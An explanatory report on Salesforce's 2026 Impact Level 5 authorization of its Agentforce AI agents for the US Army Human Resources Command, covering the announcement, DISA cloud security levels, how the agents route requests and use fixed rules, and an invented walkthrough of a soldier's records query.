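# Salesforce AI agents for administrative work in the US Defense Department

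## What was announced in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, the American software company Salesforce announced that the US Defense Department had authorized its AI agents to work with sensitive but unclassified military data. It said the Army's Human Resources Command (HRC) would be the first organization in the department to use them. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to write replies and to choose and carry out steps, such as looking up a record or routing a case. Two days later, Daniel Terrill (2026) reported the news in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* for Military Times, a site for service members.

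Salesforce issued two press releases that day. One of them, *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026), covers the authorization of Agentforce 360, the company's commercial range of AI agents, data tools and applications, at Impact Level 5 (IL5). IL5 is the department's cloud security level for controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect, including many personnel records.

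In the other release, *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce* (2026), Salesforce wrote that the command had selected the company's platform to deploy agents that would answer routine questions around the clock, summarize case histories and find policy and career information in approved Army sources. Staff specialists would still make decisions on benefits and other sensitive matters.

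Salesforce was already selling to the Army, Navy and Air Force before the August 2026 announcement. In September 2025 it created a unit called Missionforce for defense, intelligence and aerospace customers, led by Kendall Collins, the chief executive of its Government Cloud business. In an interview with Nextgov/FCW, which appeared in Washington Technology's *Salesforce launches new business unit for national security customers* (2025), Collins said the unit would work in three areas: personnel support from recruitment to retirement, logistics and supply chains, and analytics. He also said that people in the military would increasingly manage agents as well as humans.

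The name Missionforce now refers to both the Salesforce business unit and what it sells, Missionforce National Security, which makes some of the coverage hard to follow. Salesforce's *A closer look at Missionforce National Security* defines the offering as a platform and a portfolio of products for defense and intelligence agencies. An Army or Air Force office that "uses Missionforce" uses the platform, but may not have any AI agents running on it. The August authorization allows Salesforce to offer Agentforce 360 through that platform for IL5 data.

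The buyer is the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War. Salesforce uses the new name in its releases, while much of the press keeps the old one. HRC is the Army command that handles assignments, promotions, benefits and records for, by Salesforce's count, 9.2 million soldiers, veterans, civilian employees and family members.

### Customer records, chatbots and agents

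Salesforce built its business on customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps shared records about the people an organization deals with. Staff log every call, message and request in a person's record, so whoever takes the next call can see what has already happened. Governments buy the same software to keep track of their dealings with citizens. In October, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement of up to 15 years with the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs. The company promised tax staff a single view of each taxpayer's dealings with the office, so that they could settle more questions at the first contact.

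HRC serves soldiers, veterans and relatives, and organizes its work into cases. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, the command's commanding general, said in a webinar some time before the August news that HRC was introducing new case management tools with Salesforce in its call center, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The tools let the command track the number and topics of inquiries in real time. Rampy saw answering calls quickly as only part of the problem. "How do you trace that action throughout the command?" she asked. A request to the call center may pass through several offices before anyone settles it, and the CRM record keeps it from getting lost.

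A chatbot takes a question and returns text, so it can run on top of such a system, or beside it, without changing anything in it. The Army has built one for its recruiters, which *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026) presents as a way to get them information fast. An agent can also act. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, similarly defines agents as AI systems that create content but can also operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks. If a soldier writes that an award is missing from his file, a chatbot could explain how to get the file corrected, while an agent with the right permissions could open the correction case, attach the soldier's record and send both to the office that deals with awards.

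By this measure, the agents for HRC look rather modest. Salesforce presented the authorization as a step beyond chatbots to "autonomous AI execution", but answering inquiries, summarizing cases and finding the relevant policy all involve reading and writing text, which a chatbot with access to the records could also do. Of the tasks Salesforce listed for HRC, helping to route cases is the clearest one that changes anything in the system. Salesforce also wrote that the agents would "automate case management", without giving the steps, and that they would reach only preapproved data and follow prescribed workflows. Collins told reporters that some of the company's agents "ride alongside and assist" people, while others act independently once a person has prompted them. Most of the tasks listed for HRC are of the first kind.

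### Uses under contract and uses in illustration

The release on the authorization lists many more uses than the one on the Army, from childcare to battlefield data. HRC is a named customer with a contract. For the other uses, Salesforce described what the department could now do with the product but named no office that had agreed to do it.

| Use | What the agents would do, according to Salesforce | Standing on August 5, 2026 |
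|---|---|---|
| Personnel questions and cases | Answer routine inquiries, summarize case histories, find policy and career information, help route cases | HRC has a contract |
| Moves and family support | Guide families through changes of station, housing, childcare, healthcare and education, and speed up applications | Illustration |
| Recruiting | Read applicant files, flag problems with security clearance or readiness, tailor messages to candidates | Illustration |
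| Parts orders | Compare equipment logs with inventories, spot a shortage, start a purchase order for a person to review | Illustration |
| Command queries | Answer questions in ordinary language from sensor feeds and field logs | Illustration |

The parts order is the most detailed of Salesforce's examples and the one that best fits the word "agent". In it, a component on deployed equipment reports a failure. The agent checks readiness logs against supply inventories, finds that the local depot is short of the part, and starts a procurement order, which then waits for human review. To show the need for this, Salesforce cited a GAO report that 74% of US Air Force aircraft missed their depot maintenance deadlines, and attributed the delays largely to parts shortages and separate data systems. This supports the case for better parts data, but Salesforce offered no trial or pilot to show that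 an agent would have shortened the delays.

Both August releases also end with a notice that they may refer to features still in development, and that customers should base purchases on what is already available. Companies routinely attach such notices, but this one is somewhat relevant because the list of examples doesn't specify which of them an office could use today.

The Air Force comes closest to being a second case, since it also uses Salesforce's Missionforce National Security platform. In July 2026, Salesforce's *U.S. Air Force Leverages Missionforce to Modernize Sustainment and Operations* announced that a squadron was using the platform to manage a fleet of more than 84,000 vehicles. By then, according to Salesforce, the Department of the Air Force had also signed a license agreement worth $72 million. But both announcements came before the IL5 authorization for Agentforce 360,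 and DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized 'AI agents' across DOD* identifies HRC as the first part of the Defense Department with a contract to deploy Agentforce 360 in the newly authorized environment. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, had the chance to question Salesforce executives at a press roundtable the week before the announcement. It reported that more work from across the Defense Department was "anticipated to follow".

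### The headline and the documents

The documents support one authorization and one first customer. Because of the authorization, parts of the department beyond HRC can now consider the same product for the same class of data. The Military Times headline is fair if "ready to deploy" means that the department's security rules now permit the product. Neither release shows that the Pentagon as a whole had decided to hand its administrative work to Salesforce's agents and was about to begin, though a reader could easily take the headline to mean that.

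Salesforce contributed to the confusion. It used the present tense "deploys" in its headline, but wrote in the text below that HRC had selected the platform and "will be" the first to deploy it. The company also projected that the Digital Front Door, HRC's existing Salesforce-based case management platform, would save $6 million a year before any agent went into production. That strongly suggests that no agent was in production on August 5. MeriTalk was more careful, reporting the same day that HRC "plans to use" the agents.

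Terrill's article attributes the news to Salesforce from the first sentence, though the headline does not. The article gets two details wrong. It credits the $6 million to the agents, but Salesforce had tied the figure to the platform without them. It also describes the Army contract of January 2026, worth up to $5.6 billion, as a contract to build Missionforce, a unit Salesforce had launched four months earlier. The first error matters more because it makes a projection about replacing old systems look like a measure of the AI agents' value to the Army.

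The plan to give HRC agents was also older than the August coverage suggests. When Salesforce (2026) announced the January contract, it wrote that the Army was deploying a command-wide CRM system with AI, which would give HRC's 3,000 employees and soldiers their own support agent. The permission to run Agentforce 360 on IL5 data was new in August. Without it, Salesforce could hardly have offered the product for a command whose daily work is handling personnel records.

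### Who is speaking

Salesforce quoted only its own employees in the two releases. Collins and Bill Pessin, the senior vice president in charge of Missionforce National Security, are quoted in both. At the roundtable, DefenseScoop also heard from Allan Day, a retired major general who is now a vice president at Salesforce and does not speak for the Defense Department. Terrill cited one person from outside the company, Ryan Von of Salesforce Ben, a publication about Salesforce products. In an early review of the commercial version, Von had found that it did best on routine requests and struggled with more complex ones. Neither the releases nor the reports by Military Times, DefenseScoop and MeriTalk quote an official of the Defense Department or the Army on the August announcement.

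The closest thing to an official account is *Army Human Resources continuous transformation*, an article on personnel reforms that the Army published several months earlier, on March 31, 2026. In it, Nieves (2026), a staff sergeant, wrote that the Army was using AI to automate routine personnel actions and inquiries so that its professionals could turn to more complex cases. This is almost word for word the purpose that Salesforce gives for the HRC agents. Brig. Gen. Gregory Johnson, the Army's director of military personnel management, endorsed the idea in the same article. The article shows that the Army wants this kind of automation, but Nieves names no vendor or product for it. Rampy did name Salesforce, in connection with the call center and its case tracking. She also mentioned a chatbot for HRC's website. Her remarks predate the authorization.

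Between then and early December 2026, neither the Army nor the department appears to have made any public statement about the Agentforce deployment. The public description of what the agents will do at HRC, and of what they will save, therefore comes from the company selling them. The department has announced other AI products itself, and issued a release, *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*, when it added that product to the portal through which its staff reach commercial AI models. The two cases are only partly comparable, because GenAI.mil serves the whole department and HRC is one command adding software to a system it already runs. The lack of a statement is no reason to doubt that the contract or the authorization exists.

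In September, Salesforce announced partnerships with OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA to bring their models into Missionforce. Collins was again the only person quoted. On December 1, Salesforce announced Missionforce Foundry, a platform on which agencies can train and run their own models, as reported in EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI*. Neither announcement included news about the Army's agents, and the August releases gave no start date for them.

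## What the Impact Level 5 authorization permits

The authorization Salesforce announced in August covers the security of a cloud product, and each command must still approve its own use of the product before any agent goes live. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, issues these authorizations. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out the requirements for companies.

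### The four impact levels

DISA sorts data by how sensitive it is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. It uses four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA merged them into 2 and 4 without renumbering, as the cloud security company Knox Systems explains in *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026). The levels build on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government-wide program for checking cloud services, which has its own "Moderate" and "High" sets of security controls.

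| Level | Data | FedRAMP baseline | Separation from other customers | Who may work on the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information that is not CUI | Moderate | No extra rule from the department | Anyone, including foreign nationals |
| IL4 | CUI and other mission data | Moderate or High, plus department controls | Virtual separation, on shared hardware if necessary | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
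| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus department controls | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | As at IL4, with deeper background checks |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus controls for classified data | Dedicated infrastructure in approved facilities | US citizens only |

The biggest practical difference between IL4 and IL5 is that an Army command's data can't sit on the same hardware as a private company's at IL5. IL4 allows this if encryption or access controls keep the data apart. The command may still share hardware with other federal agencies at IL5. The provider's administrators also need stronger logins at IL5, with a hardware token as the minimum. Staff who can reach customer data generally need the federal background investigation for high-risk positions, rather than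 the moderate-risk one required at IL4. Salesforce's *What Is IL5* counts 47 security controls that the department adds to FedRAMP High.

DefenseScoop's report on the August announcement also mentions an "IL7" for top-secret information. DISA's guide has no such level and covers data only up to Secret. For anything above that, DISA defers to other policies and refers readers to the intelligence agencies' cloud services. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", which DISA removed in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The guide's latest release, which Knox Systems dates to December 2025, still has four levels. A table in Salesforce's explainer wrongly puts Top Secret data at IL6, while an answer further down the same page places such data well beyond IL6.

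### Personnel records and national security systems

DISA counts unclassified information as CUI if the law or a government-wide rule requires or expressly permits protecting it. Salesforce's *DoD IL4* lists personally identifiable information and protected health information among its examples. A soldier's Social Security number or the findings of a medical board would therefore normally count as CUI.

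CUI is also allowed at IL4, so the presence of personal data doesn't by itself explain why a command would need IL5. DISA describes the harm from a leak at both levels as a "serious adverse effect". A command needs IL5 if a law or regulation requires it or the owner of the information judges it necessary, and the official who categorizes the command's data has the final say. DISA also warns that some kinds of CUI, such as privacy information, may need a further assessment before they can go onto an IL4 service. That seems relevant to a command with records on millions of people.

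National security systems must be at IL5 or above. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines these to include systems used for intelligence, for the command and control of military forces, or as part of a weapon, and systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military missions. Congress excluded routine administrative and business applications, such as personnel management, from that last group.

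HRC's call center is therefore probably not a national security system. The term might well cover a system that commanders use to direct forces and that draws on personnel data to show which soldiers can deploy. For most of HRC's work, the more likely reason for IL5 is that someone judged that the records need more protection than IL4 gives.

### From assessment to a live system

A commercial product needs approval twice, first from DISA for the department as a whole and then from the command that wants to use it. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) give the usual order of events:

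1. An organization within the department sponsors the product. It sends DISA a request and lends at least two analysts to the review.
2. An accredited outside assessor, working under contract to the company, tests the product's security and reports the results.
3. A joint team of DISA staff and the sponsor's analysts checks the evidence, while the company and its assessor fix and retest whatever falls short.
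4. DISA drafts a recommendation, and a security working group from across the department comments on it.
5. DISA's authorizing official, who has the power to accept risk for the department, signs a provisional authorization. It applies to that product only, has an expiry date and comes with conditions.
6. The command's own authorizing official reviews the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that command's data and mission. If so, the official grants an authority to operate.
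7. The command registers its system, designates a certified team to defend it, and obtains permission to connect it to the department's network.

The August announcement concerned the fifth step. Salesforce writes in its explainer that a provisional authorization "officially proves" that a provider meets the required standards, while DISA more cautiously calls it "an acknowledgement of risk". Defense contracting rules normally require a commercial cloud service to have a provisional authorization before the department awards a contract.

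Sponsors can matter a good deal. Medina, in *DAF Propels DoD Cloud Modernization*, describes how an Air Force human resources division guided Oracle's business software through the process until DISA authorized it at IL4 in February 2025. When Salesforce announced the authorization of Agentforce 360, it did not name the sponsor or mention an authority to operate for HRC's agents. HRC's existing case platform must already have some such approval, and adding agents would presumably require at least a new review. A command does not need its own authority to operate if the department has granted a department-wide one, but Salesforce has claimed only the IL5 authorization.

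The department keeps a list of authorized products, with the level, status and expiry date of each. A copy from May 2025 on DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public site for security guidance, is too old to include Agentforce 360, but it shows that an IL5 listing does not always permit operational use. It lists the data company Databricks at IL5 with an interim authority to test and the words "Not Authorized for Operational Use".

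### Changes to the process in 2025 and 2026

The rules have changed several times since DISA issued the January 2025 guide. Under that edition, existing IL5 services had until the end of the year to meet a newer version of the federal catalog of security controls. In July 2025 the department told officials in a memo to check that the technology it buys, including cloud services, is secure against supply chain attacks, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

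In September 2025 the department banned vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and ordered them to keep a record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had found that Microsoft used engineers in China, overseen by supervisors in the United States, to maintain government systems for nearly a decade. DISA's guide already barred foreign persons from access to systems holding CUI. The case suggests that neither a staffing rule nor an assessment against it proves who does the work.

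FedRAMP also changed in July 2026, replacing much of its older documentation with a single set of rules and renaming authorizations "certifications", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). These changes affect IL5 indirectly because DISA builds on FedRAMP's baselines.

According to MeriTalk, DISA also plans to let vendors of emerging technology join a marketplace while they are still seeking provisional authorization, so that government customers can evaluate their products sooner. DISA hoped to have the contract out in the first half of 2027, too late to have affected Salesforce's approval. *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the first half of the military's software approval process takes the most time and "remains almost entirely unaddressed" by the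 reforms so far.

### The scope of Salesforce's authorization

Salesforce announced that the department could now use the "full capabilities" of Agentforce 360. It lists the agents themselves, the data service that connects them to records, the Tableau Next analytics software and a marketing product meant for recruiting. The authorization excludes Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, according to a footnote in the announcement. The government version, GovSlack, is authorized only at IL4. An office could discuss IL4 material there but would have to keep IL5 data out, including anything an agent had drawn from IL5 records.

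The authorized version runs on GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that Salesforce describes as physically and logically isolated and operated only by US personnel. Amazon has its own approval for GovCloud at IL4 and IL5. Salesforce can inherit many of its security controls from Amazon, but DISA requires an application to pass its own assessment even when the cloud beneath it has approval. Salesforce could lose its authorization if Amazon lost the one for GovCloud.

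The approval apparently also restricted which models Salesforce could use. Salesforce executives suggested to DefenseScoop that the company had to attest that it had disabled Anthropic's models.

In the same release, Salesforce announced its work for the intelligence agencies. That work takes place in a separate top-secret environment, which the company told DefenseScoop is fully air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks. Teams build software in an unclassified environment and then deploy it to the top-secret network, an approach Salesforce calls "develop low, deploy high". The IL5 authorization does not permit running anything on that network. It doesn't cover Secret data either, and Salesforce announced no IL6 authorization for Agentforce 360. An Army office could not, for example, use the August approval to run agents on Secret readiness reports.

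### Security and correct answers

For an IL5 assessment, the company has to show how it separates customers, where it keeps the data and who on its staff can reach it. Department users must sign in with the department's smart card or an equivalent token. Stored data needs encryption, preferably with keys that only the department controls. Where that isn't possible, the command has to analyze the risk before it moves any data across. DISA also forbids providers to mine the department's data for any purpose outside the contract, which seems to rule out training a commercial AI model on soldiers' records unless the contract allows it.

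The checks continue after approval, with monthly vulnerability scans, yearly assessments and deadlines of 30 to 180 days for dealing with weaknesses. A company must give 30 days' notice of a significant change, which DISA defines as one likely to affect the system's security. DISA can revoke the authorization if an unapproved change alters the product's risk. It is unclear whether a significant change would include a new language model that ran in the same place, under the same controls, but answered questions less accurately.

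DISA does not describe any test of whether an agent's answers are correct or its actions appropriate. If a soldier asks when he becomes eligible for retirement, an agent could read the right record over an encrypted connection and still give the wrong year, even though every safeguard described above worked. An agent with permission to route cases could likewise send one to the wrong office. IL5 does require "high integrity", but in security rules integrity means protection against improper changes to data, and an agent can give a wrong answer without changing any data.

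Impact Level 5 isn't specific to AI. Okta (2026) announced the same kind of IL5 authorization for its login software two weeks before Salesforce's announcement. The authorization also doesn't guarantee security. Researchers have found flaws in the commercial version of Agentforce, and DISA gives no warranty that following its guidance "will make a system 100 percent secure".

The command's own review is the natural place to test how agents behave. Its authorizing official can ask for more testing and impose restrictions, though DISA describes both in terms of security. Salesforce has promised that HRC's specialists will still make the decisions on benefits. DISA's IL5 requirements don't include such a rule, so this too depends on how the company and the Army set up the agents.

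Salesforce argues that the protections save time. Allan Day, a retired general at the company, told DefenseScoop that he wanted "anybody" in the military to be able to build on the platform quickly, because "the basics are set" and the guardrails are built in. "It's not a speed bump," he said. The authorization supports Day's point about the basics, because a command that buys finished software inherits most of its security controls from the provider, and its officials can reuse the test results instead of assessing the whole product again. That should save work, although Salesforce gave no figures.

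"Guardrails" can also mean limits on what an agent says and does, which is how Salesforce uses the word when describing its ready-made agent templates. The authorization is much weaker evidence for these limits, because it shows that DISA accepted the service's security but doesn't establish whether the templates stop an agent from giving bad advice or starting the wrong procedure. Day's "anybody" also needs some qualification. Under DISA's rules, the command remains responsible for its data, user accounts and the settings it controls, so an airman who builds an agent can proceed only as fast as his command's approval allows.

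## How a Salesforce agent handles a request

Most of the guardrails in Agentforce are settings that a customer chooses when it builds an agent. Salesforce documents these settings in detail for the commercial version, but it does not appear to have published the ones used for HRC's agents. The Army's version presumably runs on the same underlying software.

A builder assembles an agent from subagents, actions and instructions. A subagent is one of the agent's jobs, such as resetting passwords. Salesforce called these "topics" until April 2026, and some of its pages still use that name. An action is a task set up in advance, such as looking up an order. Instructions are guidance in plain English on how to do the job. The Atlas Reasoning Engine, the software that runs the agent, puts these pieces into a prompt whenever it needs a decision from the language model.

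### From question to reply

The engine starts by classifying the request. It gives the model the conversation so far and the name and short description of each subagent, and the model picks the closest match, according to Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce. The model can pick only one subagent at a time, but it picks again with every new message, so people can change the subject. A message that fits no subagent goes to a hidden "Off Topic" subagent, which has no actions. The engine doesn't give the model a subagent's full instructions at this point, so a vague description can send a question to the wrong subagent even if the instructions are carefully written. Kharrat and van Leuken advise builders to stay under about ten subagents, with about ten actions each, because the model tends to confuse options that sound alike.

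The engine then sends the model the chosen subagent's instructions and its list of actions. The model can answer, ask the person for a missing detail, or run an action, but only one on the list. Some actions run ordinary program code or a fixed series of steps that Salesforce calls a flow, some query another system, and others use a language model to write something, such as a summary. After each action, the engine adds the result to the conversation and has the model choose what to do next. Salesforce's *Discover the Atlas Reasoning Engine* describes this as a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing.

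Kharrat and van Leuken give the example of a customer who asks about the warranty on a watch. The agent looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two watches, and asks which one the customer means. The main attraction of leaving the choice to a model is that nobody had to program that follow-up question. The cycle ends when the model determines that the request is complete, when no suitable action remains, or when the engine reaches its limit on model calls.

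Before sending a reply, the engine checks that it is based on the results of the actions and stays within the subagent's scope. The check is not fully independent, because Salesforce lists it among the points at which the engine calls a language model. It may well catch a date that appears nowhere in the records, but is less likely to catch a real date taken from the wrong record.

### Where the information comes from

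The agent looks up facts about a person through an action that queries a database and returns particular fields. It looks up rules by searching a document library for the passages closest in meaning to the question. The engine then adds those passages to the prompt so the model can use them to write its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend keeping policies in the library, where staff can update them, and telling the agent not to answer if it finds no applicable policy.

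Builders can narrow the search with filters. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* describes a bank's agent that sees only mortgage documents when a customer asks about a mortgage. The action that fetches the customer's interest rate can reach only that customer's account. The agent can also cite its sources so that people can check the answer. A citation won't help much if the library still holds a regulation that the Army has replaced, because the soldier who checks it would find the outdated rule in a genuine Army document.

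Personnel data often sits in several systems. Salesforce's data service, Data 360, offers "zero copy" access, which means it queries records in the system that already holds them and retrieves only the requested data. If a clerk corrects a soldier's rank at noon, an agent that looks it up a few minutes later should find the new rank. The traditional approach is to copy all the data into a central database, which falls out of date between updates and gives attackers a second target.

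In August, Salesforce promised that data is "never copied, moved, or duplicated outside its secure boundary". This promise doesn't rule out copies inside the boundary. The fields a query returns become part of the prompt, and some may end up in the logs. Searching documents by meaning also requires an index, which usually contains copies of the text. With zero copy, a command can avoid duplicating its personnel database, but it would still have to decide how long to keep the details that build up in prompts and logs.

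### Permissions and logs

An agent opens records with the permissions of a Salesforce user. If it assists an employee, it normally uses that employee's permissions. If it serves the public, it generally has its own account and can open any record available to that account. An agent for soldiers might therefore need an account with access to a very large number of files. Permissions alone would not stop it from showing one soldier another's record, so a filter or fixed rule would also have to limit each lookup to the records of the person who signed in.

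Salesforce's permissions can limit which kinds of records an account can open, which individual records, and which fields within them. Salesforce calls these permissions the "primary controls" for outside agents that connect to its platform, because the customer can't know what other limits those agents have. Relying on permissions seems sensible for Salesforce's own agents too, since an agent without access to medical fields can't reveal them even if the model misreads a question.

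Salesforce also offers data masking, which replaces names and other personal details with placeholders before a prompt reaches the model. But according to Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer*, masking is currently disabled for agents and works only for other AI features, such as suggested replies. Personal details that an agent looks up can therefore reach the model unmasked. Salesforce relies instead on agreements with its model suppliers. OpenAI may not store prompts or replies, according to Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*.

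According to Salesforce's *Agent Script*, builders can see which subagents the model selected, which actions it triggered, how stored values changed and how long each step took. A separate audit trail tracks each prompt from step to step. Salesforce advertised "auditability" for the defense product in August, but its guide to the commercial version lists the trail as optional, so a command may have to switch it on. Missionforce Foundry, the platform Salesforce announced in December, also records where data came from to help audit agents' actions, EconoTimes reported. Someone who knows the rules would have to read these logs to find cases where an agent answered a question it should have passed on.

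### Why Salesforce added more fixed rules

Earlier versions of Agentforce left almost every decision to the model, and Salesforce now acknowledges that this caused problems. Agents could handle the same request in different ways, so a process that passed its tests might behave differently in real use. They lost track of completed steps and sent people back to repeat them. Even a simple question needed at least three model calls, which added cost and delay. Salesforce also writes that in a regulated industry, "the agent decided" is "not a defensible answer in a compliance review".

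The company's remedy is Agent Script, a language in which builders write parts of the process as code. It was in a pilot in October 2025, and a public test version was planned for November, according to Winkelmeyer (2025), who leads Salesforce's work with outside developers. The new version of Agentforce built around Agent Script became generally available in February 2026.

With Agent Script, a builder can make certain steps run before or after the model's turn, regardless of what the model would have chosen. The script can also hide an action until certain conditions are met. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the script checks the account details, the transfer limit and the balance. The transfer action does not appear on the model's list until all three checks pass, so a customer can't persuade the model to use it early. By contrast, Salesforce calls an instruction telling the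 model to "always run" a check "a suggestion", because the model may not follow it.

| Decision | How Agentforce settles it |
|---|---|
| Which job a request belongs to | Usually the model, though a script can route clear cases |
| Whether the person has proved their identity | A fixed rule, if the builder writes one |
| Which records the agent may open | Fixed permissions and filters |
| Which permitted action comes next | The model, unless a script forces a sequence |
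| What an action does once it starts | Mostly fixed code, except where the action itself calls a model |
| How to word the reply | The model, unless the script prescribes the text |
| When to pass a case to a person | The model following instructions, or a fixed rule |

Salesforce warns that fixed rules can also go wrong in several ways. If a condition stays true after an action has run, the model may call the action repeatedly. Code meant to run before the model's turn also runs after every action, so if that code changes a record, it could make the change more than once. The engine sometimes skips code meant to run after the model's turn because it has already shown an action's result to the user. And if the builder lets the model decide whether a condition holds, the rule is hardly better than an instruction.

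A script can control which subagent and actions are active, but wherever it leaves the wording to the model, the model can still write something false or off the subject. Kharrat and van Leuken therefore overstate the script's control when they say it can make it "mathematically impossible" for an agent to discuss unapproved subjects.

Salesforce advises software architects to use code by default, while Kharrat and van Leuken recommend starting with the looser methods and adding fixed rules where the agent proves unreliable. They say complex scripts are often "overkill" for agents that answer internal HR questions, but they want a script for identity checks and legally required steps. That would be a reasonable dividing line for HRC. An agent needs little scripting to explain where to find a form, but it shouldn't open a soldier's file until a scripted check has confirmed who is asking.

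### The Missionforce Policy Engine

Someone still has to turn the Army's regulations into rules that software can run. In September 2026, Salesforce announced the Missionforce Policy Engine, which is meant to do much of this work. An agency supplies an approved policy document, and an OpenAI language model writes the rules as code, along with test cases to check the code. People must review and approve the result before the agency uses it.

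The model therefore does its main work before anyone asks about their own case. Once an agency has approved the code, the same facts should produce the same result each time, which an agent that reinterprets the policy for every request can't guarantee. Salesforce gives the example of a state Medicaid program, which provides health coverage to people on low incomes. When a family's income changes, the system applies the current rules, determines whether a child still qualifies, and records how it reached the decision.

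Human review is the weak point, because the same model writes the code and the tests. Suppose a policy gives people three years to file a claim after discovering an error, but the model counts from the day the error occurred. If it makes the same mistake in the test cases, the code will pass them all. A reviewer who looks only at the test results would approve the code, while one who compares it with the policy line by line has a good chance of finding the problem. Some policies also leave room for judgment, such as by allowing late claims "for good cause", and code can do little with these cases except send them to a person.

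Salesforce wrote much of the announcement in the future tense and did not say that HRC would use the product. It also plans to connect the Policy Engine to ChatGPT so that citizens can ask policy questions in ordinary language. The rule would remain fixed, but a language model would again explain it to the public, and could explain a correct rule badly.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

When an agent drafts a reply for an employee, the employee can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone else. In *Trust Layer*, Salesforce advises checking such suggestions for accuracy and bias, and editing or discarding the poor ones. Employees can check case summaries too, but those who read a summary instead of the whole file may not notice what it leaves out.

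When an agent answers soldiers directly, no person reads its answer first. Salesforce projects more than 55 million agent conversations a month at HRC at full scale, or about 18,000 for each of the command's roughly 3,000 staff. People could check only a small sample, so accuracy has to come from the permissions, the fixed rules and the model itself.

The company's parts-shortage example falls in between, since the agent prepares the procurement order without help but the order then waits "for human review". Salesforce doesn't explain what makes it wait. An instruction to stop would be a much weaker safeguard than an account without permission to approve orders, which would block the agent even if the model made a mistake. The order could also look reasonable even if the depot already has the part under a different stock number, so the reviewer needs to check the inventory too.

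### An invented example: a records question at night

All the details of the following case are invented, and HRC has not published a workflow for it. Some weeks ago, a sergeant reported that her file shows the wrong date for her last promotion. At 11:40 p.m., she signs in to ask what has happened to the correction and adds that a promotion board meets next month.

A fixed rule confirms that she has signed in and stores her identity, so that every lookup applies only to her file. The model then has to classify her message, and it could make its first error here, because she mentioned both a correction and a promotion. If it chose the subagent for promotions, she might get an accurate explanation of how boards work but nothing about her case. Suppose it chooses the subagent for records corrections.

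The agent looks up her open cases and finds two, one about the promotion date and one about a missing training course. It asks which she means, and she picks the first. The agent can read that case's status, the date of the last change and the list of documents received, but not her medical records or the case staff's private notes. The status is "awaiting documents", and the list shows that HRC has no copy of her promotion order. The agent searches the approved guidance, finds the passage on supporting documents, and tells her what is missing and how to upload it, with a link to the source.

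This answer could be wrong even if the agent does everything correctly, for example if she emailed the order to HRC yesterday and nobody has entered it yet. Zero-copy access gives the agent the latest entry in the system, but that entry can be out of date. The model could also word the status too optimistically, such as by calling her case "nearly complete". The check before the reply might catch that claim, since nothing in the record supports it.

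She uploads the order. The agent may attach it to the case, change the status to "document received" and put the case in the queue for the morning. It can't change the promotion date, because none of its listed actions do that and its account lacks permission to edit that field. A specialist has to compare the order with the file and decide whether to change the date.

Then she asks whether HRC will finish before the board meets, and what she should do if it doesn't. The agent can quote a published processing time if there is one. But it can't promise a date, and advice on the board could affect her career, so it must hand the conversation to a person. Salesforce says only that sensitive matters "can still be routed" to specialists, which leaves HRC to decide what triggers the handover. No specialist is on duty in this example, so the agent creates a task for the morning, tells her it has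 done so, and summarizes the conversation for whoever takes the task.

The worst mistake could be the model leaving the board's date out of that summary, because the specialist may then treat the case as routine and get to it too late. The sergeant would have no reason to suspect a problem, since every reply she received was correct. HRC could guard against this with a fixed rule that marks a correction as urgent whenever a board is due within 60 days. The rule would need to take the date from a reliable record, because the model might miss it in the conversation.

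## The Army's Human Resources Command

A records question like the sergeant's would normally reach HRC through the Army Service Center, the command's call center at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One HRC directorate matches soldiers with assignments, another looks after reservists, and the Adjutant General Directorate handles evaluations, promotions, casualty affairs and the call center, according to the U.S. Army Human Resources Command's *Human Resources Command Overview* (2024). The Army formed HRC in 2003 through a merger. In *HRC History*, the command called itself the largest human resources organization in the world.

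In fiscal year 2020, the Army's Human Resources Command (HRC) reassigned more than 106,000 active-duty soldiers and held 101 selection boards, the panels that compare soldiers' records to choose whom to promote or put in command (U.S. Army Human Resources Command, 2020). It also handled 18,480 disability cases and about 310,000 performance evaluations. Each career manager for enlisted soldiers was responsible for an average of 2,500 of them. HRC had 3,710 staff that year, over a quarter of them contractors. Salesforce now puts HRC's staff at more than 3,000.

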